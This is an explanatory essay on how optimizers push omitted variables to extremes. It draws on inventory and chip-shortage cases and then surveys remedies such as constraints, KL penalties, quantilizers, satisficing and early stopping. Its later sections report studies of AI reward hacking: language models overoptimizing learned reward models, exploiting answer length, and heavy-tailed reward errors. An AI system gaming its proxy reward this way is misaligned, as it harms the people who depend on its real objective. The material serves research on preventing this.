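When chips ran short worldwide, Toyota's stock helped at first. In February 2021, its finance chief said the company had one to four months' supply of various components and didn't expect the shortage to affect production, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Three days later, another earthquake disrupted its suppliers, and Toyota had to halt some production lines for two to four days.

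The shortage is weaker evidence against lean production than it may seem. In January 2022, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* summarized responses from more than 150 companies. Buyers' median stock of the scarcest chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than 5 in 2021. That low level resulted from the shortage and was not a target buyers had chosen beforehand. With so little stock, closing a foreign chip factory for two or three weeks could shut down an American plant.

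Demand had also risen by as much as 17 percent, and chip factories were already running at more than 90 percent of capacity. If supply had stayed at its 2019 level while demand was 17 percent higher, 40 days' stock would have lasted about eight months, and 80 days' stock about sixteen. More stock would have delayed the shortage, but only more factories could have ended it. If all buyers had tried to build up their stock at once, they would have made the shortage worse.

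Masks and other medical supplies ran short in 2020 for a similar reason. Hospitals worldwide suddenly needed far more than usual. In the newsvendor example, a seller with 126 units would be almost as unprepared for a demand of 1,000 as a seller with 100.

### Costs that fall on other people

Automakers built nearly 8 million fewer cars in 2021 than expected, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. The automakers lost revenue, workers lost wages, and buyers had to wait. A company has little reason to count the losses to workers and buyers when it decides how much stock to hold.

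Suppose each missing unit costs the seller 9, as before, and costs other people another 90. The seller still does best with 126 units. If everyone's losses are counted, each missing unit costs 99, and the best stock is about 147. Holding the extra units would cost the seller about 12.5 per period and save other people about 76.

The seller's objective includes resilience, its stock isn't at a corner, and it has priced its own risk correctly, but it still holds less stock than would be best for everyone affected. A company that held more might also have trouble recovering the cost. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) argues that competition may not compensate firms for holding extra stock, so they tend to hold little.

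### How close companies came to the corner

Companies cut their stock, as Russell's claim predicts, but most stopped well short of zero. The just-in-time firms in Ortiz's data held stock worth about 9 percent of annual sales, or 34 days of sales, compared with 14 percent for the other firms. *Inventories, Diversification, and Trade Vulnerabilities* (Lafrogne-Joussier, 2025) found that French manufacturers that import held enough parts and materials in 2019 to last about 50 days on average. Only about 7 percent of them held none.

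Low stock also doesn't necessarily mean low resilience. The largest French importers held less stock relative to their purchases than the smallest, but bought each product from more countries. Lafrogne-Joussier identified 174 products that looked vulnerable because French firms bought them from at most two countries and a few exporters dominated world supply. For 95 of these, the importers had at least a month's stock on average. One form of protection can replace the other, so anyone who checks only whether spare stock has fallen, or only the number of suppliers, may underestimate resilience.

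The case therefore supports a limited version of the claim. Cutting stock saves money, so spare stock competes with the objective, and the studies of French importers and American manufacturers suggest that the cuts hurt companies when supplies failed. But ordinary shortages show up in a company's accounts, so most firms keep some stock. The clearest corner solutions probably involve individual parts with a single source and no spare stock, which may not be visible in a company's average stock level.

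### What companies did afterwards

*Patterns in firms' inventories and flexibility levels* (Wiengarten, Repasky and Durach, 2023) found that most manufacturers exposed to the 2011 earthquake held more raw materials in the longer term. The increase came mainly from firms that already held a lot, so the firms closest to the corner moved least. The firms that made these changes also seemed to perform worse, although the researchers call that finding preliminary.

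French importers' stock rose from about 10 percent of their available inputs in 2018 to 16 percent in 2023, though inflation may have affected the figures for the last two years. In the United States, stock had begun to recover before the pandemic. Horwich (2022), in *Death to inventories! (Long live inventories.)*, links this to imports from China, which led manufacturers to hold more stock as insurance against long and unreliable shipping.

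Other firms became leaner instead. Paraskevas, Wiedmer and Craighead (2025) found this when they compared US firms in industries that imported products affected by the 2018 tariffs with firms in other industries. Disruption can make a buffer more valuable, but it can also leave firms with less money to pay for one.

The car industry was vulnerable again in October 2025, when a trade dispute interrupted supplies from Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. European carmakers warned that their stock of Nexperia chips would last only a few weeks, but that approving substitutes could take several months, according to electrive's *Automotive industry warns of production disruptions amid semiconductor crisis* (2025). S&P Global (2025) noted that distributors' stock, though not intended as a reserve, gave carmakers some extra time.

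Nexperia earned only about 5 percent of the revenue in its part of the car market but sold a much larger share of the chips, so its chips must have been cheaper than its competitors'. Honda estimated that the shortage would cost it 150 billion yen, according to Jiji Press' *Honda Lowers Full-Year Profit Forecast* (2025). A Honda executive blamed the company's practice of buying some parts from a single supplier, as World Auto Forum's *Honda cuts annual operating profit outlook on EV cost hit* reported. When a cheap part can stop a whole production line, running out costs many times as much as storing spares, so the newsvendor formula gives a large buffer. Much of the industry still had no such buffer four years after the previous chip shortage.

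The Iran war prompted another round of stockpiling in 2026. In an August survey, 81 percent of supply chain professionals said their businesses were building up stock or were about to, according to *The Iran war has companies stockpiling like the Pentagon* (Occhino, 2026). The Swiss packaging maker SIG added about €80 million of stock in the first half of the year, part of it deliberately. *Manufacturers Build October Buffers as Supply Shortages Stay Elevated* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that a measure of precautionary stockpiling in North America more than doubled in a month in October.

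These buffers may not last. SIG's finance chief said the company might run its extra stock down by the end of the year or keep it, depending on how volatile markets were. Managers who built up stock because they expected disruptions will have reason to reduce it if they expect fewer after the war.

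## Keeping the solution away from the corners

Toyota's rule that suppliers must hold two to six months' worth of chips keeps that stock away from zero. Toyota could write the rule only because it knew that chips mattered and had a rough idea of how many months would be enough. Other remedies require less knowledge, which is useful because the most harmful omitted variable may be one nobody thought of. The remedies below are in rough order of how much the designer has to know, starting with the most.

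### Limits

If the owner requires the factory to spend at least 20 of its budget of 100 on safety, the best plan is to spend exactly 20 on safety and make 40 widgets, 10 fewer than without the requirement.

The owner has to name the variable and know a safe level for it, and the limit protects only that variable. When Dantzig capped the bouillon cubes, bran took their place. A similar substitution can happen within the category that the limit protects. Suppose new lighting counts as safety spending and also adds 0.1 widgets per unit of money, while guards on the machines only prevent injuries. The best plan then spends all 20 units of safety money on lighting, makes 42 widgets and buys no guards.

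*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) makes a similar complaint about reinforcement learning with constraints, arguing that it moves the difficulty from designing the reward to specifying the constraints and their weights.

### Penalties

A penalty lowers the score for certain values of the variable instead of ruling them out. For example, the factory's score could be the number of widgets minus a penalty whenever safety spending falls below 20.

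| Penalty | Safety spending | Widgets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 |
| 0.4 × shortfall | 0 | 50 |
| 0.6 × shortfall | 20 | 40 |
| 0.01 × shortfall squared | 0 | 50 |
| 0.05 × shortfall squared | 15 | 42.5 |
| 0.5 × shortfall squared | 19.5 | 40.25 |

A penalty proportional to the safety shortfall either has no effect or eliminates the shortfall entirely. Each unit of safety reduces output by half a widget, so a penalty below 0.5 per unit changes nothing, and one above 0.5 raises safety to the full 20 units. With a squared penalty, each further unit of shortfall adds more to the penalty than the last, so the best plan can stop between the two extremes. A squared penalty can still be too weak. With a weight of 0.01, the first unit of safety reduces the penalty by only 0.39 points, which is less than the half widget lost.

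Designers often penalize the size of every variable without naming a desired level. In the school with the score 2*a* + *b*, subtracting 0.01 for every hour of any lesson still leaves 100 hours of maths. Subtracting 0.01 times the sum of the squared hours gives 75 hours of maths and 25 of reading. Sport still gets nothing, because the penalty pulls every variable towards zero and so never rewards adding hours of sport.

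The penalty has to pull the solution towards something better than zero. If the school now gives 40 hours to maths, 40 to reading and 20 to sport, and the penalty is 0.05 times the sum of the squared changes from that timetable, the best plan is 50, 40 and 10. Sport keeps 10 hours because somebody had already included it in the current timetable. Similarly, the smoothness penalties on robots worked because engineers had noticed the jerking.

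### Holding everything else still

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* considers a system that improves the attributes in its proxy while keeping every omitted attribute at its starting value. The proxy is true utility with those starting values filled in:

proxy(covered attributes) = true utility(covered attributes, omitted attributes as they were at the start).

The proxy equals true utility in every state where the omitted attributes haven't changed (Proposition 2, proved by substitution). Any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in true utility.

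If the recommender has to leave diversity and well-being at 4, it stops when it runs out of capacity. True utility is then 19.66, close to the maximum of 20.

If a system followed a rule to hold every omitted variable still, the designer wouldn't need to choose a safe level or a weight for each one, and even variables that nobody thought of would be protected. But a system can't hold still what it can't detect, and the list of things to detect is long and mostly unknown. Researchers have tried to limit how much a system changes the world as a whole, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain hard to do robustly. A factory can't make a widget without changing something, so somebody has to decide which changes count, and that again requires naming the variables. Taken literally, the rule would also forbid the recommender from improving its users' well-being.

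A second proposal fixes that last fault by changing the proxy repeatedly. In each round, the proxy covers only the most and the least sensitive attributes, where sensitivity is the true utility gained per unit of cost, and the system holds the others fixed. Suppose the recommender starts with revenue at 8, engagement and diversity at 4 each, and well-being at 2, for a total of 18.

1. Revenue is the least sensitive and well-being the most. Trading one for the other brings both to 5.83, and the total to 19.66.
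2. Revenue and engagement then meet at 5.
3. Well-being and diversity do the same, and the total reaches 20.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process converges to the best state if true utility is concave, the cost function is convex, and their compactness condition holds. Neth objects that the process requires measuring every attribute and its effect on true utility; a designer who could do that would have little need for a proxy.

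### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Instead of listing variables, a designer can point to behaviour that has been acceptable so far and penalize departures from it. Developers of language models do this routinely. They start from a *reference* model, which gives each possible answer a probability, and train it to get more reward while subtracting a penalty for moving away. The usual penalty is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence), the average of log(*P*/*P*₀) over the new model's answers, where *P* is an answer's new probability and *P*₀ its reference probability. The objective is

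average reward − β × KL divergence,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best probabilities in a few lines:

1. The probabilities must add up to 1, so add λ × (sum of the probabilities − 1) to the objective, where λ is a multiplier for that constraint.
2. At the best point, the slope with respect to each answer's probability is zero. For an answer with reward *R*, this means *R* − β(log(*P*/*P*₀) + 1) + λ = 0.
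3. Rearranging gives log *P* = log *P*₀ + *R*/β + a constant that is the same for every answer.
4. Therefore *P* = *P*₀ × e^(*R*/β) / *Z*, where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

According to *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), maximizing reward with a KL penalty for moving away from a reference distribution is the same calculation as updating a belief, with the reference as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

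Suppose a planning program has learned to imitate the factory's past managers, who paid for safety in 90 percent of their plans and skipped it in 10 percent. Plans that skip it make more widgets and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The share of plans that skip safety rises from 10 percent to 23 percent when β is 1, and to 99.96 percent when β is 0.1.

The penalized solution is never exactly at a corner, because every plan with a positive reference probability keeps some probability. With the weaker penalty it is still very close to one, at 99.96 percent. With the stronger penalty, 77 percent of the plans still pay for safety, although neither the reward nor the penalty includes safety explicitly. Staying close to familiar behaviour can therefore protect a variable that nobody thought of, as long as the familiar behaviour treated it well. If the old managers neglected that variable,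 the penalty preserves the neglect too.

The penalty also doesn't correct errors in the reward. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that if two images are equally likely under the reference, the ratio of their new probabilities depends only on the difference in their proxy rewards. If the worse image scores 0.2 higher and β is 0.1, the generator produces it e² (about 7.4) times as often as the better one.

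Some developers periodically reset the reference to the latest model and continue training, which weakens the protection. In theory, ten complete rounds with β at 1 multiply the probabilities by the same factors as one round with β at 0.1, so safety almost disappears from the plans. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) confirmed the equivalence for proxy reward but found that resets gave significantly higher true reward than a lower β. The formula can't explain this difference because it describes only the model at the end of training, not how the model gets there.

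### How far is too far?

Somebody still has to choose β, or a budget for the divergence. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when the budget is too large. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimized language models against those. As the divergence grew, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

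With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

*d*(*A* − *B* × *d*)

when the system generated many answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, and

*d*(*A* − *B* × log *d*)

under reinforcement learning. *A* and *B* are constants that depend on the reward model. By the first formula, the gold score peaks at *d* = *A*/(2*B*) and is back where it started at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to searches over up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

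Larger reward models and more training data made the decline less severe. The KL penalty, though popular, did not change the gold score at any given divergence, so it worked only by making training stop sooner. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

Methods that skip the separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also described how often answers from models trained this way beat human ones. Correcting for answer length, a variable that models are known to exploit, didn't remove the decline in this rate and may have made it worse.

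A recent result connects the budget to the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model training as a choice among answers whose true rewards follow a bell curve. If *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data and *K* the divergence budget, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log *M* and *K*).

The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data, because a smaller budget wastes information and a larger one lets the optimizer exploit errors. More data brings slow gains. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log *M*) by only 40 percent.

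In experiments over that range, again with a large reward model in place of people, the best gain closely followed √(log *M*). Plain log *M* fitted almost as well, and the two were indistinguishable in tests of the smallest proxies. The evidence is therefore stronger for slow growth than for the specific square-root form.

### Rare behaviour with enormous scores

A limit on average divergence can miss a change that affects very few answers. Suppose the reference model gives a worthless answer once in a trillion times, and a faulty reward model scores that answer at one million. Raising its probability to one in 100,000 adds 10 to the average reward. The KL divergence is only about 0.00015, because the model behaves as before almost all the time.

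This requires errors with a *heavy tail*, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not exponentially rare. If the probability of a score shrank like e^(−score), an answer scoring 1,000 would have a reference probability of e^(−1000). Giving that answer 1 percent of the time would add 10 to the average score, but it would also create a divergence of almost 10.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward while diverging arbitrarily little from the reference model. Such a policy may have no higher true utility than the reference model. If the reward errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, then true utility grows without bound as the penalty on divergence is weakened. The theorem doesn't establish that training will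 find one of the bad policies in the heavy-tailed case.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found scores that mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring string 1 percent of the time would have produced a divergence of about 13 and a gain of only about 0.02. These findings are reassuring about those two models, but the researchers expect real errors to depend on true utility, and the favorable result for light-tailed errors assumes independence. Capping the reward would rule out a heavy tail.

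Another fix is to penalize rare behaviour more heavily. Laidlaw and colleagues replace the KL divergence with the *chi-squared divergence*, the average of *P*/*P*₀ − 1 over the new policy's choices. Raising a one-in-a-million behaviour to one in a hundred gives a KL divergence of 0.08 but a chi-squared divergence of 100. They also compare the situations two policies reach, not just their actions, because small changes in action can add up. In a diabetes treatment simulator, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step left patients with blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

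Their theorem gives a minimum gain in true reward. Let *r* be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, and measure each gain in standard deviations under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × chi-squared divergence)) / *r*.

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a divergence of 1, true reward must rise by at least 0.5. If the same proxy gain requires a divergence of 4, the bound falls to −0.25 and no longer guarantees that true reward rises.

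The table gives true reward in four of their tests, where higher is better. The pandemic proxy left out the political damage from some decisions, and the diabetes proxy gave more weight to the price of insulin than to health.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Diabetes (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
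| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |

Every policy became worse than the one it started from without a penalty but improved with the chi-squared penalty, including the pandemic policy, whose penalty had no term for political cost. These results use the strength of each penalty that gave the best true reward, so a designer who can't measure true reward can't tune the penalty that way.

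All these methods need a trustworthy reference, and a language model's reference is usually only a prediction of what people would write. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio, Russell et al. (2024) prove that a KL limit stops being reliable for an advanced system when the reference is a Bayesian prediction of a trusted policy. The formula for *P* suggests how this can happen. A predictor that is unsure what a trusted person would do has to give strange actions some probability, and a large enough reward can multiply that probability until those actions become common. They found some evidence of the problem in a real language model, though they consider current systems too weak to show it fully. They propose replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

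The familiar penalty is still standard. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), which proposes a new way to limit the damage from imperfect rewards, describes modern language-model training as reweighting the original model's output probabilities by e to the power of the reward.

### Asking for enough

Giving an optimizer a target instead of asking for the maximum can still push it to an extreme. Armstrong's objection to the factory that aimed for exactly 30 widgets applies to any such target. If the factory is scored on its squared distance from the target, the average penalty equals the variance of output plus the square of the average miss. Once output is right on average, the factory can still improve its score by making output steadier, if necessary to a degree that no ordinary factory reaches. The same is true of any smooth score that peaks at a target, because the score has to curve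 downwards around the peak, and that curve penalizes variation.

A pass mark does not keep the solution away from the corners either, because an optimizer can keep raising its chance of passing. Suppose the score is 1 if output is between 14 and 16 and 0 otherwise, and output follows a bell curve centred on 15. The chance of passing is about 20 percent with a standard deviation of 4, 68 percent with 1 and 99.99 percent with 0.25. Each improvement may take more backup machines, more inspections and more control over suppliers. Yudkowsky makes the same point about a machine that gets full marks for putting four buckets of water in a cauldron. It might still keep refilling the cauldron to raise its chance of success from 99.9 to 99.99 percent.

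Both machines maximize the chance of reaching a modest goal. A true *satisficer*, which accepts any good enough option, would take the first plan with at least a 99.9 percent chance of success. Nothing in its rule makes it go further, but nothing makes it reject a plan that floods the workplace either, since a flooded workplace contains a full cauldron. The plan it picks depends on how it generates candidates. If one of its components proposes the simplest plan to save disk space or computing time, the result could still be extreme. A plan to build a helper that maximizes might also be good enough.

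A satisficer needs to know only what counts as enough. Satisficing removes one reason to push omitted variables to a limit, but it doesn't protect them.

### Choosing at random from the better plans

A *quantilizer* combines a modest goal with familiar behaviour. Jessica Taylor developed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *New paper* (2015), the institute's announcement, describes it as a safer alternative when the utility function omits something the operators care about. Its example is a system that trades stocks for profit and could cause a market crash.

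A quantilizer starts with a distribution of plans, such as those people usually make. It ranks them by the objective and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, keeping their relative frequencies. No plan becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was originally. On any scale where harm is never negative, the average harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times what it would be with the original plans, even if nobody knows what the harm is.

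If one plan in 1,000 skips safety, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 picks such a plan at most 1 percent of the time. The probability of picking the worthless answer with a score of one million would rise from one in a trillion to at most one in 100 billion, because a quantilizer uses only the ranking of the scores.

The guarantee is weak when bad plans are common. In the factory where 10 percent of past plans skipped safety and scored highest, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 would skip safety 20 percent of the time, and one with *q* = 0.1 would always skip it. The guarantee also weakens over separate decisions, because the increases in likelihood multiply. If the system makes ten decisions with *q* = 0.1 each, some sequences can become 10 billion times as likely as before.

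Being stricter may not even improve the plans. Kwa and colleagues analysed a similar procedure, choosing at random among options whose proxy reward is above a threshold. If the errors in the proxy are independent of true utility and have a much heavier tail, average true utility returns to its original level as the threshold rises, because the highest scores then come almost entirely from errors.

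Marklund and colleagues reach a related conclusion about AI systems that optimize a fixed, imperfect objective over outcomes. In their model, a system that acts at random is useless but harmless, and a very capable one is catastrophic. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and keeps the system useful. The result supports limited optimization in general, but the designer has to find the right limit for a particular system.

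### Stopping early

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule for when to stop optimizing a proxy. As with the machine that could run fast or slowly, a policy corresponds to a point in a flat-sided region, and both the proxy and true utility are linear there. An optimizer that always increases the proxy as steeply as possible moves in a straight line until it hits a side, then moves along that side. True utility may rise until the optimizer hits the side and fall afterwards.

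Let θ be the largest possible angle between the direction that improves the proxy fastest and the one that improves true utility fastest. The rule is to stop when

proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × the proxy's steepest slope.

A movement can lower true utility only if it is more than 90 degrees from true utility's direction. While the proxy's slope is above this level, the movement is within 90 degrees of every true utility that lies within θ of the proxy, so it can't lower any of them.

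Suppose the factory starts with 20 widgets and 20 spent on safety. It first raises output to 40, which uses up the budget. To raise output further, it moves along the budget line, giving up two units of safety for each extra widget. The proxy then rises by only 1/√5, or about 0.45, per unit of distance.

- If θ is 30 degrees, the threshold is 0.5, and the factory stops at 40 widgets and 20 on safety.
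- If θ is 20 degrees, the threshold is 0.34, and it continues to 50 widgets and no safety. That is correct, because a true utility within 20 degrees can't value a unit of safety at more than 0.36 widgets, and it costs half a widget.

The designer only has to set an upper limit on how much the omitted variables could matter in total, without listing them. That limit is hard to justify for variables that nobody thought of. The description of the factory must also include safety, because if it records only widgets, the increase from 40 to 50 looks as direct as the first stretch. The angle also depends on the units, since the rule has to treat some amount of safety spending as the same distance as one widget.

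In 30,400 runs on small artificial problems, Karwowski and colleagues found that true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent. Their rule prevented every fall but lost an average of between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the type and size of the problem. The reward is lost because the rule stops optimization as soon as any permitted true utility could decline. The guarantee doesn't hold if θ is too small.

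Neth's version, "chill optimization", replaces the angle with human judgement. People build the best proxy they can, let the system optimize it, stop when things start to get worse, then look for a better proxy and repeat. They only need to notice whether true utility is rising or falling, not measure it, and they can notice a decline even if its cause is a variable they never thought of. In the recommender example, stopping at the right moment would leave true utility at 19.66 instead of 14.14.

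Neth doesn't promise that this beats doing nothing, since things may get worse from the first step. The system also has to let people switch it off. A decline can be hard to see or explain. Its causes may be unrelated to the optimizer, or another problem may hide the good the optimizer is doing. Delay is a more serious problem, because the harm may already be done by the time it becomes visible. A company that cuts its spare stock can see its results improve for years before an earthquake closes its only supplier.
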